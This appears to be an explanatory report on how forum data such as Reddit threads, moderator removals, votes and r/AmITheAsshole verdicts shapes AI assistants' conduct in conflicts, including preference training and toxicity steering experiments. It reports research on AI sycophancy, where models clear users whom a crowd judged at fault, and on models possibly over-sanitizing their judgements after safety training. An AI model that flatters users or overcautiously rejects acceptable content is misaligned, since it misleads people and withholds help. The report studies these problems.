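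The researchers had a language model suggest controversial topics for twelve political subreddits, and active members confirmed that the topics were relevant and acceptable there. The survey, which drew 439 responses, then asked members for their own opinion, what they thought most others believed, and whether they would post. People who thought they were in the minority kept quiet 72.1% of the time and were half as likely to post as people who thought they were in the majority. They were also less likely to upvote a post that agreed with them, so votes won't recover the missing opinions.

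Self-silencing can make a view much rarer in the record than in the community. If 40% of a community hold a view and each of them is half as likely to post as the other 60%, the view will appear in only 25% of posts. Something similar may have happened on r/politics, where Zhao and colleagues found that 74.4% of shared links had a liberal slant while 58.6% of active members described themselves as liberal. That gap could also have other causes, such as liberal members enjoying posting more.

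Strict moderation may also discourage people from speaking up. Members of communities whose moderators removed more were less willing to share a minority opinion, although the researchers had expected them to be more willing because they would have less abuse to fear. This seems to conflict with the experiment on r/science, in which pinned rules brought in more comments from newcomers. But that experiment announced rules without necessarily making moderators stricter, and the newcomers were not sharing unpopular political views. The survey result is also only a correlation. Communities with more bitter arguments may both need stricter moderators and frighten more people off.

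None of this measures temper, and people with minority opinions don't necessarily stay calm. But it is plausible that calmer people also keep out of hostile threads. In the ConvoWizard survey, most ChangeMyView members who responded were less inclined to join a discussion they expected to turn uncivil. If people who dislike fights stay out of them, the threads where someone most needs to calm things down will contain the fewest people likely to try. The record would then understate how many people would answer an insult calmly. Removing hostile replies has the opposite effect, making calm look more common than it was, but the two errors may not cancel out.

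The surviving text also lacks moderators' private messages. Interviews with Wikipedia administrators and open-source moderators show that some moderation happens in private, but not what share. It may include some of the more skilful work, because people find it easier to back down without an audience. A moderator who understands that will move the conversation to private messages, and only the locked thread and the posted warning will stay public.

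Public scrapes of forums contain none of the private exchanges between moderators and angry members. This is unfortunate for training an assistant, because these exchanges are among the few forum conversations that resemble a chat with one. In both, two people try to sort out a problem without anyone voting on their replies.

### What developers choose to keep

Developers select further from the text they manage to copy. In 2021, according to Fortune (2025), researchers at Anthropic identified the subreddits with the highest-quality training data, including ones about gardening, history, relationship advice and thoughts people have in the shower. Reddit cites the researchers' paper in its lawsuit against the company. The paper is too old to show what Anthropic does now, but it illustrates how this kind of selection works.

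The choice of communities also affects how much text moderators have already removed. Removal rates in the multilingual sample ranged from zero to 21.74%, so one subreddit may be almost complete while another is missing about a fifth of what people wrote. The choice also changes the kind of conflict in the data. A gardening forum presumably has fewer fights than a political one, and its fights are probably more like the one about the backup script, where someone wants help and is annoyed with the answer. Relationship advice forums contain a lot of conflict, but mostly as one party describes it afterwards to strangers, so a model can learn more from them about how people describe arguments than about how they behave during them.

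Filters on single comments can remove more examples of de-escalation. If a developer applied a minimum score like the one OpenAI used for GPT-2 to comments, it would exclude most quiet exchanges, because few people are still reading, and fewer are voting, by the time a helper has calmed somebody down eight replies into a thread. LIMA's filter against first-person answers would exclude most of the rest. Training experiments can show better than the forum record what a model loses when toxicity filters remove hostile text from its training data.

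All these filters tend to keep comments that make sense by themselves, but the comments in a recovery depend on earlier ones. The last line may be "ok, that worked, sorry about earlier", which contains no information about servers but is the only evidence that the helper's approach succeeded.

### Live captures, late scrapes and licensed feeds

Two developers could both train on "Reddit" but have different text if they copied it at different times or under different terms. The table shows what each route would keep in principle.

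| | Live capture | Scrape a year later | Licensed feed that honours deletions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insult that a moderator removed after an hour | Kept | Lost | Probably lost |
| Insult that its author deleted after a month | Kept | Lost | Lost, unless training came first |
| Calm reply to either insult | Kept, with the insult | Often kept, without the insult | Often kept, without the insult |
| Final vote count | Needs a second visit | Kept | Probably kept |
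| Thread in a community banned after six months | Kept | Lost | Probably lost |
| Private message from a moderator | Lost | Lost | Lost |

A live capture is by far the best source for studying how people respond to insults, but a comment copied within seconds of being posted has hardly any votes. The collector has to come back later to learn what the community thought of it. The researchers who collected the 4.6 million removed comments also had to visit twice, for a similar reason.

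Pushshift, the archive that Baumgartner and colleagues describe, combines the first two routes. It holds 5.6 billion comments and 652 million posts from June 2005 to April 2019, but it began collecting only in 2015 and filled in the earlier years afterwards. Moderators and authors had therefore already removed or edited some of the older text before Pushshift collected it. Each comment records when its author posted it and when Pushshift retrieved it, which helps to separate the two parts. A comment retrieved within seconds is probably as its author wrote it, while a thread retrieved five years later lacks any insults that moderators or authors removed in that time.

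The archive is also missing some posts and comments. Reddit numbers both in sequence, so Gaffney and Matias looked for absent numbers. Medvedev and colleagues recount that 0.65% of posts and 0.043% of comments were missing between January 2006 and February 2016. Before 2008, around 80% of posts were missing. When someone collected the data again, the same numbers were absent, so Reddit may have skipped some numbers without any content being lost.

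Gaps like these hardly matter for threads about insults. At a rate of 0.043%, a thread of 20 comments has less than a 1% chance of missing one. At the 1.8% removal rate for English subreddits, the chance that moderators have removed at least one would be about 30% if removals were random. But removals cluster in heated threads, so fewer threads lose comments, and those that do are the ones that matter here. Counting missing numbers also fails to detect these removals, because a removed comment keeps its number and loses only its text.

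What developers get by licensing forum text depends on the contract. Google pays Reddit $60 million a year for training data, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. Licensees can use Reddit's compliance API to learn that a user has deleted something. Removing the deleted text protects people who have changed their minds, but it also removes the evidence that they did. A developer can delete a comment from its files as soon as the notice arrives, but that doesn't undo the training of a model that has already used it.

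In its complaint against Anthropic, Reddit alleges that the company scraped its site without permission to train Claude. Reddit also argues that without a licence or the compliance API, nobody can confirm whether deleted posts are still embedded in the model. If the allegation is right, Anthropic's copy might be a better record of how people behave in a fight than the text still on the site, because it contains words their authors had withdrawn. Researchers also have to decide whether to keep such words. Chandrasekharan and Gilbert kept comments that moderators had removed but left out those that users had deleted, because everyone they consulted felt the two were different.

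The dispute so far has been about which law applies. Reddit sued Anthropic in a California state court in June 2025 with five state-law claims, including breach of contract and unfair competition. Anthropic moved the case to a federal court, arguing that it was about copyright. In March 2026 a federal judge disagreed and sent it back, partly because Reddit's claims go beyond copying to cover privacy commitments to its users and alleged misrepresentations by Anthropic. Such an order settles where a case is heard but not who wins it, as Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court*.

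Anthropic then asked the state court to end the suit, arguing again that copyright law overrides Reddit's claims. At a hearing in August, the judge seemed receptive to Reddit's privacy argument but gave no sign of how he would rule, as Miller (2026) reports in *Reddit, Anthropic clash over whether copyright law bars Calif. scraping suit*. No ruling had come to light by early December 2026. If the suit goes ahead, the two sides will have to exchange evidence, which could show when Anthropic copied Reddit's threads and whether the insults were still in them. Anthropic's system cards leave out this information.

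## Do community rules and votes record good conduct or local custom?

Even a complete copy of Reddit, insults included, would contain only two signs of which replies people thought were good: moderators left them up, and readers voted for them. Both signs depend on where the reply appeared, so a developer who trains on either one gets some mixture of local custom and judgements about conduct.

### Norms of the whole site, of groups and of single communities

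In *The Internet's Hidden Rules*, Chandrasekharan, Samory and colleagues (2018) looked for the norms behind 2.8 million comments removed from 100 large subreddits. They used the same collection of removed comments as Chandrasekharan and Gilbert, and likewise trained a classifier for each subreddit. They then grouped subreddits whose classifiers tended to agree about what to remove. For each group, they picked out comments that its classifiers would remove and most others wouldn't, and sorted them by topic. Three people read ten comments from each topic and named the norm.

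"The Internet's Hidden Rules" lists 8 "macro" norms enforced by at least 96 of the 100 classifiers, 21 "meso" norms shared by groups of subreddits, and 15 "micro" norms found in single subreddits. For 32 of the 100 topics, the readers couldn't agree on what was wrong with the comments.

| Level | What moderators remove | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Macro | Personal attacks; racist, homophobic and misogynistic slurs; telling people they are too sensitive; abuse of moderators | Nearly everywhere |
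| Meso | Jokes and sarcasm | 22 mostly strict subreddits, including r/science and ChangeMyView |
| Meso | Comments that only say thank you | 18 subreddits, including r/explainlikeimfive, and a group of three for videos and pictures |
| Meso | Conceding a good point | Four subreddits, including r/churning |
| Micro | High-school science theories | r/askscience |
| Micro | Merely agreeing | r/BlackPeopleTwitter |

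An assistant should avoid most of what the macro norms forbid, including telling an upset person that they are too sensitive, a mistake it could easily make in milder words. But the norms also forbid criticism of moderators, attacks on Reddit and unwelcome opinions about Donald Trump. These last three prohibitions protect the venue or keep threads on topic. An assistant doesn't need to correct a user who complains about its maker.

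Some meso norms work against de-escalation because moderators remove comments that thank someone or concede a point. Thanks tended to be more common in the Wikipedia conversations that stayed civil, and a concession often ends an argument. Chandrasekharan and colleagues suggest that such comments are useful to the two people involved but noise to everyone else following the thread. That reason doesn't apply in a private chat, where nobody else is following, but a model trained on what these moderators left up would still see fewer threads that end with thanks.

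The norm against thanks is believable, since it appeared in two groups and also in r/AskReddit and r/askscience. The finding that moderators in a group of 43 subreddits remove "excessive hedging" is harder to accept. The example begins "maybe that is how you interpreted it", and a moderator could have removed it because the whole argument had gone off topic. The three readers saw each comment without its thread, and they saw only comments selected by classifiers with an average F1 score of 71%.

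### What the written rules leave out

A developer might try to separate conduct from custom by reading each community's rules. Kim, Beniwal and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding the Rule Book*, instead used the same removed comments to find the criteria that moderators apply in practice. They split each comment in two, had a model score the pieces separately, and added the scores to predict whether moderators had removed the comment. A model trained this way can also score a short phrase by itself. The researchers trained one model for each subreddit and compared the models' scores, which run from 0 to 1. Moderators had removed half of the training comments, so a phrase that carries no information about removal should score about 0.5.

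| Phrase | r/politics | r/Games | r/history | Average across subreddits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Trump" | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.79 |
| "Russian" | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| "holy shit" | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.50 |

"Russian" scores so high in r/politics because people there used it as a personal attack, accusing each other of being Russian spies. In most other communities it was an ordinary adjective. A general toxicity filter would probably miss it and might instead flag the swearing, which r/politics tolerated.

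In r/fantasyfootball, phrases such as "should I use" predicted removal. The subreddit has a rule against threads about a member's own team, so these were probably people asking in the wrong place for individual advice, which an assistant is meant to give. In r/Games, moderators often removed comments that criticised game companies, although neither the "be civil" rule nor the ban on low-quality comments obviously covers such criticism.

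Written rules were a poor guide to what moderators removed. Given only the subreddit's name, ChatGPT predicted removals with an average F1 score of 0.70, which fell to 0.68 when the official rules were added. A much smaller model trained on each subreddit's past removals scored 0.81. The rules helped in some subreddits, raising ChatGPT's score in r/fantasyfootball from 0.32 to 0.48, but the trained model scored 0.82 there.

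One danger of training on removals is that a classifier can learn to react to a subject, whatever the commenter's attitude to it. In 16% of subreddits, moderators had removed more than 90% of the comments in the dataset that contained the word "mod". The 90% figure probably comes from the balanced dataset, where half of all comments are removed ones, so it overstates the removal rate on the site. Kim and colleagues put Reddit's usual removal rate at about 5%, and at that rate 90% in the dataset corresponds to about 32% on the site, which is still six times the usual rate. Of 60 classifiers tested, 16 flagged all 50 invented comments that mentioned a moderator without criticising anyone.

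Removals are also better evidence about gross insults than about the remarks that lead to them. Phrases that insult someone's intelligence outright, such as "you are an idiot", had an average score of 0.84. Phrases that question someone's competence, such as "you should have" and "you have no idea", averaged 0.56, barely above the level that carries no information. The helper's remark about page one of the manual is of the second kind, so a model could learn from removals that the asker's reply was out of line, but it would learn very little about the remark that provoked it.

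### What different communities reward

Votes might fill that gap, since readers can reward a gentle answer over a curt one even when neither breaks a rule. In *VALUESCOPE*, Park, Li and colleagues (2024) studied what voters reward in 13 subreddits about gender, politics, science and finance. Popular comments differ from unpopular ones in many ways, so the researchers tried to vary one quality at a time. They had a language model rewrite real comments at five levels of a quality such as formality, keeping the content the same. A second model, trained on the subreddit's votes, then predicted how each version would score.

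In the paper's example, someone writes "ty!", which has a formality of 0.2 and a predicted score of 2. Rewritten as "thank you", the comment has a formality of 0.4 and a predicted score of 5. Both versions express gratitude, so the method attributes the three extra votes to the added formality.

In the politics subreddits, formal and neutral comments did about equally well, and predicted votes fell steeply as comments became more casual. Readers of r/libertarian favored formality most. Readers of r/askscience rewarded supportive comments much more than readers of its parody, r/shittyaskscience, did. People adapt to these differences. Members of r/wallstreetbets, a forum known for profanity and reckless trades, wrote more politely and formally when they posted in r/stocks. The politeness of their recorded comments therefore depends partly on the forum they were posting in.

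Despite this variety, readers in all 13 subreddits preferred supportive comments to toxic ones, though to differing degrees. This is the best evidence here that votes record more than local custom, but it is indirect. Nobody voted on the rewritten comments, so the preferences come from a prediction model, which picked the higher-scoring of two real comments about 74% of the time. Park and colleagues also used only direct replies to posts, so their finding covers how to treat someone who has asked or announced something and may not hold for replies to an insult.

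### How votes become preference pairs

Early replies have longer to collect votes, so preference pairs that mark whichever reply has more votes as better would often reward replying early.

The Stanford Human Preferences dataset, which Ethayarajh and colleagues built from Reddit in 2022, has a simple remedy. A pair counts only if the reply with the higher score is also the later one. Kumar, Park and colleagues (2024), in *COMPO*, adopted the same rule, along with a requirement that the better reply have at least twice the votes of the other. Two invented pairs from the home-server forum show how it works:

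| | Earlier reply | Later reply | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pair | Right answer with the jab, 9 am, 10 votes | Right answer without the jab, 11 am, 24 votes | Kept, with the later reply marked as better |
| Second pair | Right answer with the jab, 9 am, 40 votes | Right answer without the jab, 6 pm, 6 votes | Dropped |

In the first pair, the gentler reply overcame a late start, so readers probably preferred it. In the second, suppose people read the thread until 7 pm. The jab earned four votes an hour for ten hours, while the gentler reply earned six in its only hour. A simple vote count would mark the jab as better even though the gentler reply was gaining votes faster. The developer can't use the rule to establish which reply was better, so they discard the pair.

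The rule corrects only for time. If someone posts a pun about backups at noon and it gets 90 votes, the pair passes and the pun is marked as better than the answer. Pairs also pass when the votes reflect agreement rather than quality. Kumar and colleagues point out that the same two comments on immigration would get very different votes in r/askliberal and r/Conservative. The rule also ignores the number of voters, so four votes against two counts the same as 4,000 against 2,000, although two more readers could have reversed the first result. Because Reddit tends to show high-scoring replies first, a late reply that gets a few quick votes gains visibility that has little to do with its quality.

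For de-escalation, the choice of which comments to compare may matter more than any of this. Kumar and colleagues used only direct replies to the original post. They also dropped any pair containing a comment by the original poster, or one that its author had since edited or deleted. These are reasonable ways to get clean questions and answers, but they exclude the asker's "you idiot" and anything the helper writes back, because both come deeper in the thread. The pairs can show which first answers people like, but they contain no examples of anyone responding to an insult.

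### Can a model learn a community's taste?

Kumar and colleagues wanted to know whether a model does better when it knows whose votes it is learning from. They collected about 1.4 million training pairs from 187 subreddits, chosen because their members were likely to disagree, and put the name of the subreddit in front of each question. They then trained a model with direct preference optimisation, a method that uses pairs without first training a separate scoring model. It minimises

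loss = ln(1 + e^(−*βm*)), with *m* = ln(*p*(better)/*p*₀(better)) − ln(*p*(worse)/*p*₀(worse))

where *p* is the probability the model now gives to a reply, *p*₀ is the probability it gave before this stage, and *β* controls the strength of the effect. At the start *m* is zero and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the better reply and halves that of the worse one, *m* is about 1.39, and with *β* at 1 the loss falls to 0.22.

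GPT-4 then judged which of two answers would get more votes in a given subreddit. It chose answers from the model given the subreddit's name over answers from one without it in 55% to 62% of cases, depending on the topic. When the researchers supplied the wrong subreddit's name, answers did worse than with the right one, winning 41% of comparisons in politics and 48% in finance. Human annotators preferred the model given the subreddit's name 46.5% of the time and the other model 37.1% of the time; the rest were ties. The difference was largest for r/Conservative.

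These results show that local taste exists, but a simpler test suggests that it may not be the largest part of what votes record. Scoring models that saw only the question and two replies picked the higher-voted reply 63% to 66% of the time. Adding the subreddit's name raised this by at most 1.2 percentage points. This may be partly because the question often reveals which subreddit it came from, and partly because much of what wins votes is common to all subreddits. With or without the name, the models got around a third of the pairs wrong, presumably in part because luck affects votes.

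*VASTU* (Goyal, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models recognise what communities value, using 75,000 comments from 15 subreddits. "Valued" comments were those in the top 5% of their subreddit by score, and the others came from the bottom 70%. Each result below is the chance that a model ranks a random valued comment above a random one from the other group, so guessing gives 0.50.

| Method | Result |
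|---|---|
| Preferring the less toxic comment | 0.45 |
| GPT-5-mini, best prompt | 0.57 |
| GPT-4o, with the subreddit's description and the parent comment | 0.62 |
| Small language model (Gemma-3-4B), fine-tuned, with the same context | 0.71 |
| Small classifier (ModernBERT), trained on all 15 subreddits together | 0.73 |
| The same classifier, trained on each subreddit separately | 0.74 |

Without special prompting, the general-purpose models also missed more than 80% of the valued comments. They tended to reject comments that were short, funny or profane, as well as inside jokes in gaming communities. Goyal and colleagues suspect that safety training has taught these models to confuse "desirable" with "sanitized". That is plausible, but they didn't test it. The models are no longer current, and the comments date from 2016 and 2017.

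The votes may also explain part of the models' apparent failure. A comment may fall in the bottom 70% because it arrived after everyone had left rather than because readers disliked it, and no model can detect late arrival from the text. The table also supports separate local models less strongly than the researchers' conclusions do, since training on all 15 subreddits together lowered the best classifier's score by only 0.01.

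The toxicity result is the biggest problem for anyone hoping to learn calm conduct from votes. Goyal and colleagues found that, among comments moderators had left up, the less toxic of two was slightly less likely to be the valued one. This seems to contradict the preference for supportive comments that Park and colleagues found in all 13 of their subreddits. But Park and colleagues compared gentler and harsher versions of the same comment, while Goyal and colleagues compared unrelated comments, where a rude joke can easily be valued above a courteous remark that adds nothing. Readers may well like kindness when other things are equal, but other things are seldom equal in ordinary voting data.

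### Treating the typical reply as the preferred one

Many communities have no usable votes. Gerard and Volkova (2026), in *Density-Guided Response Optimization*, propose using what people in a community normally write as a substitute. Their method has five steps:

1. Collect posts and replies that the community has accepted, meaning that members engaged with them or left them standing.
2. Convert each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings become points close together.
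3. For a new post, find the 150 most similar earlier posts and take the replies to them.
4. Measure how densely those replies cluster around each candidate reply to the new post.
5. Mark the candidate in the denser area as the better one, and train a model on the resulting pairs with direct preference optimisation.

The density around a candidate is proportional to the average of e^(−*d*²/(2*σ*²)) over the earlier replies, where *d* is the distance to each one and *σ* sets how quickly influence fades with distance. For example, with three earlier replies and a *σ* of 1, a candidate at distances of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 averages 0.60, while one at distances of 1.5, 2 and 2 averages 0.20. The first therefore becomes the "preferred" reply.

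To check this against real votes, the researchers took pairs of replies from the Stanford dataset and hid which reply had won. The supervised model in the table was trained on labelled pairs.

| Subreddit | Density method | Supervised model |
|---|---|---|
| r/askhistorians | 72% | 74% |
| r/askhr | 71% | 75% |
| r/asksciencefiction | 65% | 72% |
| r/asksocialscience | 64% | 80% |
| ChangeMyView | 61% | 68% |
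| r/askbaking | 60% | 65% |
| r/askculinary | 57% | 72% |

The method picked the community's choice more often than chance in every subreddit, and was most accurate where the vote was most lopsided. But the pool of earlier replies in this test included replies that had lost past votes as well as ones that had won, so the method was measuring how typical a reply was. The typical reply won about six or seven times in ten.

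That shortcut is reasonable for a question about employment law, but it would work badly for insults. If calm replies to attacks are as rare on a forum as annotators found them to be on Twitter, they lie in a sparse area, and the method would usually mark some other reply as better.

Gerard and Volkova then trained models on eating-disorder communities from Reddit, Twitter and specialised forums, where asking members to rate replies could do harm. The researchers used language models to judge the replies for relevance and "authenticity", or how well they matched the community's tone. On the Reddit data, the method beat an untrained model in 75.4% of comparisons, but beat ordinary fine-tuning on the same text in only 53.8%. One sample reply, to a person about to binge, kindly acknowledges that such moments are hard and suggests a pause to breathe.

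Neither criterion measures whether a reply is good for the person who reads it. If the regulars on a forum congratulated each other for skipping meals, congratulations would be the typical reply, and a judge could fairly call them authentic. Gerard and Volkova acknowledge that acceptance "should not be treated as normative endorsement or consent", and that the method will reproduce a community's harmful norms and misinformation. People who only read or have left the community don't influence the result, and people who coordinate their activity can distort it. Gerard and Volkova advise against using the method to align models in general or across a whole platform.

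The method can also fail when no bad norm is involved. In one exchange about whether unofficial versions of the weight-loss drug semaglutide are safe, a member who appears to be a doctor warned that nobody knows where the ingredients come from. Both candidates generated for training were useless. The method ranked a line about low-carbohydrate diets above a confused question about a pharmacy, and that ranking would have gone into training as if it were the community's preference.

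### When a crowd's verdict is useful

Crowds look more trustworthy when people ask them to judge conduct. On the subreddit r/AmITheAsshole, people describe a personal conflict and readers reply with a verdict, usually "You're the Asshole" or "Not the Asshole". Researchers use these verdicts to detect sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users or take their side.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, gave 11 models 2,000 posts whose writers the crowd had judged to be at fault. On average, 51% of a model's replies described the writer as not at fault. The human figure is 0% only because the researchers chose posts with that verdict, and individual readers would surely have excused some of the writers.

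The same study contains the best argument for consulting a crowd. In two experiments with 1,604 people, those who received flattering responses about a conflict became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends. They also rated the flattering responses about 9% higher in quality. A developer who trained only on such ratings would reward flattery. Strangers on a forum have much less reason to spare the poster's feelings, so their verdict can expose an error that the poster's own rating would reinforce.

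The newest figures come from Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*. They tested four models in public apps and through the programming interfaces (APIs) that developers use. Their percentages combine four measures of sycophancy, so they aren't directly comparable to the 51%.

| Model | In the app | Through the API |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 81.6% | 63.6% |
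| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.8% | 45.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 60.5% | 68.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 57.4% | 47.1% |

Most sycophancy research uses APIs, so it may understate how much sycophancy ordinary users see. Companies add instructions and other features to their apps, perhaps to make them warmer, but the study can't show which of these is responsible.

Three of the four measures use posts in which the crowd condemned the poster. They track whether the model validates the poster's feelings or behaviour, softens its criticism, or accepts the poster's account of the situation. The first two overlap with de-escalation. A reply that tells the owner of the lost photographs that anyone would be upset, then gently says that the insult was unfair, could count as sycophantic on both. Klem and Peters acknowledge that such replies can be appropriate empathy and that a higher rate isn't always worse.

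The fourth measure avoids this problem. The model is given the same conflict twice, once from each side, and has to answer with one of the two verdicts. It counts as sycophantic if it clears both narrators, because a model that clears whoever is speaking has not judged their conduct. DeepSeek cleared both narrators in 82.3% of cases through the API but 43.0% in the app, while ChatGPT did so 24.2 percentage points more often in the app than through the API. The measure is imperfect because some conflicts are misunderstandings in which neither person did anything wrong.

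Researchers disagree about how far to trust the verdicts. Cheng and colleagues describe their posts as having a clear consensus, while *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) treats posts from the same subreddit as cases that typically have no single correct judgement. Both descriptions can be true of different posts, but a verdict alone doesn't show how close the vote was. In *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026), the label is the verdict of the top-rated reply, so a reply's joke or being posted early could affect the label much as it affects a preference pair. Klem and Peters also warn against treating the verdicts as objective moral truth, because they come from one community with its own culture. Voters have also heard only the poster's side, so a verdict against the poster is more convincing than one in the poster's favour.

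A verdict can be a useful check even if the reply around it is a poor example of conduct. Readers of r/AmITheAsshole are expected to call people assholes, which no developer wants an assistant to do. Training a model hard against sycophancy could push it toward that habit. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* therefore measures two error rates: how often a model clears people the crowd condemned, and how often it condemns people the crowd cleared. A model that condemned every user would get a perfect score on the first measure alone.

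## What does hostile text do to a model when it is kept in training?

Developers who train on forum threads have to decide whether to keep hostile text, such as "you idiot". Some filter it out of pretraining because they expect a model that has rarely seen insults to rarely write them. Others keep some of it so that the model can represent hostility clearly and later training can steer the model away from it. Experiments support both approaches, but nearly all of them measure the wording of short passages or a model's choices on a test, not how the model treats an angry person.

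### What filters achieve

The oldest filters drop any page that contains a word from a banned list. They need little compute, but they miss the helper's line about page one of the manual because it contains no banned words. Later filters score each text with a toxicity classifier and drop any text that scores above a threshold.

In *IF-GUIDE*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) tested two kinds of filter, a word list and a classifier, as baselines for a newer method. They trained small models from scratch on a billion tokens (pieces of text), then had each model write 25 short continuations for each passage opening. Without a filter, a model with a billion parameters wrote at least one toxic continuation for 59% of the openings. The word list cut this to 45% and the classifier to 36%. The 36% is a best case for the classifier, because the researchers also used it to grade the results.

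The filtered model also wrote toxic continuations for 51% of toxic openings, compared with 20% of harmless ones. The higher figure is more relevant to an assistant under attack, which always has hostile text in its context.

*Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, a 2026 study of very small models, reports that removing the 3.39% of training sentences that were toxic or hateful significantly reduced bias but slightly harmed performance. Removing the same number of harmless sentences harmed performance equally but reduced bias less, so the smaller dataset alone did not cause the drop in bias.

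In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. They trained one model only on safe text. They trained the others also on material made from harmful web pages, including versions rewritten to explain the danger and invented dialogues in which someone refuses a harmful request. Under ordinary sampling, the model trained only on safe text was the most likely to go along with harmful requests straight after pretraining. However, its training also included none of the refusal dialogues, so the lack of harmful text may not be the cause.

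### The 4chan experiment

The best-known case for keeping hostile text is *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The paper starts from an earlier finding by Longpre and colleagues that toxicity filters make models worse at recognising toxicity and at most kinds of question answering. Recognising toxicity matters for assistant conduct because an assistant has to recognise a jab before it can decide whether to ignore it.

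Li and colleagues pretrained Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, on C4, a cleaned collection of web text, mixed with varying amounts of posts from 4chan. 4chan is an anonymous forum known for unrestricted and often abusive discussions. The clean text stayed at about 20 billion tokens, while the 4chan share rose from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points. They trained a model on each mixture twice, from different random starting points.

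Their main way of reducing toxicity was steering, which changes a model's internal activity while it writes. Olmo-1B has 384 attention heads, small components that pass information between words. For each head, the researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that tries to tell toxic from harmless text using only that head's output. A successful probe yields a direction: the further an output lies along it, the more likely the text is to be toxic. The researchers chose 30 heads and pushed their outputs the other way as the model wrote. In simplified form, each output *h* becomes

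*h* − *αv*

where *v* is the toxicity direction and *α* is the strength of the push. The model's parameters don't change, so a developer can adjust the strength at any time.

The table compares the clean model with the one trained on 10% 4chan text. The toxicity scores run from 0 to 100 and come from Perspective, the classifier used in several of the Twitter and Reddit studies. ToxiGen contains text about minority groups, and RealToxicityPrompts contains openings chosen to draw out toxic continuations. The last column is the average pretraining penalty, −ln *p*, on ordinary web text, where lower is better.

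| Training text | Steering | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| Clean | Weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| Clean | Medium | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| Clean | Strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan | Weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% 4chan | Medium | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| 10% 4chan | Strong | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

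Without steering, the 4chan model was more toxic than the clean model, but with steering at any of the three strengths, it was less toxic. However, strong steering damaged its general ability to predict text. The penalty rose from 2.62 to 3.23, which means the typical probability it gave to the correct next token fell from about 7.3% to 4.0%.

A fairer comparison is between the 4chan model under medium steering and the clean model under strong steering, because that damage is almost the same in both. The 4chan model is still far less toxic on ToxiGen, at 8.2 against 19.8, but does slightly worse on RealToxicityPrompts. The researchers trained their probes on ToxiGen texts, which may explain part of its advantage on that benchmark.

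The benefit peaked when about 10% of the training data was 4chan text. Beyond that, toxicity under steering rose again, though it stayed below the clean model's. Li and colleagues advise developers to find the right share by experiment rather than treat 10% as a general rule.

Assistant developers rely heavily on fine-tuning and preference pairs, so Li and colleagues' tests of those methods may matter more. After direct preference optimisation, the clean model scored 29.7 on RealToxicityPrompts and the 10% model scored 13.0, while the penalty was almost the same for both. After ordinary fine-tuning, the scores were 28.0 and 25.8. Keeping hostile text in training therefore helped a lot with preference optimisation but very little with ordinary fine-tuning.

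Nobody appears to have repeated the 4chan experiment on a much larger model. The larger-scale 2026 studies test a related idea, using documents about how AI systems behave.

### Why hostile text might make a model easier to steer

Li and colleagues' explanation starts from the fact that a model has to represent more concepts than it has internal dimensions. Some concepts must therefore share space, and their directions overlap. The researchers measure a concept's "entanglement" as its largest overlap with any other:

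*E*ᵢ = max |*v*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ|, over all *j* ≠ *i*

where each *v* is a direction of length one. An entanglement of 0 means the concept's direction is at right angles to all the others, and 1 means it lies on the same line as another. Suppose the directions for toxicity and medical vocabulary overlap by 0.8. Pushing the model 10 units away from toxicity also pushes it 8 units away from medical vocabulary. If the overlap is 0.2, the side effect is only 2 units, so a developer can push much harder.

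The researchers propose that rare concepts end up more entangled with others. In a toy experiment, they trained a tiny model with four internal dimensions on 12 patterns. When some patterns were rare, they overlapped heavily with others, and the overlap dropped sharply as the researchers added examples of the rare patterns. By analogy, a model trained on filtered text has seen little toxicity, so it may represent toxicity in a direction it also uses for something else.

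The evidence from the real models is weaker. Probes were about one percentage point more accurate on average in the model with 25% 4chan text than in the clean one, and more of its heads had very accurate probes. But steering worked less well at 25% than at 10%, so easier separation can't be the whole explanation. Sam and colleagues' results also suggest that models with cleaner separation don't always behave more safely. The earlier they introduced their rewritten material, the more cleanly a probe separated safe from harmful text. Yet under ordinary sampling, the safest models were often those that received the material only after 20% or 60% of pretraining.

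Toxicity may not have a single direction. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) describes it as spread across a model's layers, and cites evidence that preference training bypasses the parts that produce toxic text without removing them. If so, knowing where hostility is represented is useful, but anyone who can alter the model may be able to make it produce toxic text again.

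### Penalising or rewriting the hostile words

Coalson and colleagues' own method, IF-Guide, has nearly the opposite aim: to stop the model from forming toxic representations in the first place. It uses influence functions, which estimate how giving more weight to a piece of training text would change what the model writes. The score for each training token is

*S* = (*g*_toxic − *g*_safe)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ *g*_token

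where each *g* describes how the penalty on some text changes with the model's parameters, and *H*⁻¹ adjusts for how sharply the penalty curves. The score is high when learning the token would also make toxic passages more likely, without doing the same for harmless ones.

The researchers select the highest-scoring tokens and their immediate neighbours, up to 2% of the training text. An ordinary token to which the model assigns probability *p* adds −ln *p* to the training loss, while a selected token adds ln *p*. Lowering a selected token's probability from 0.2 to 0.01 changes its contribution from −1.6 to −4.6, which reduces the loss, so training pushes the model to make that token less likely.

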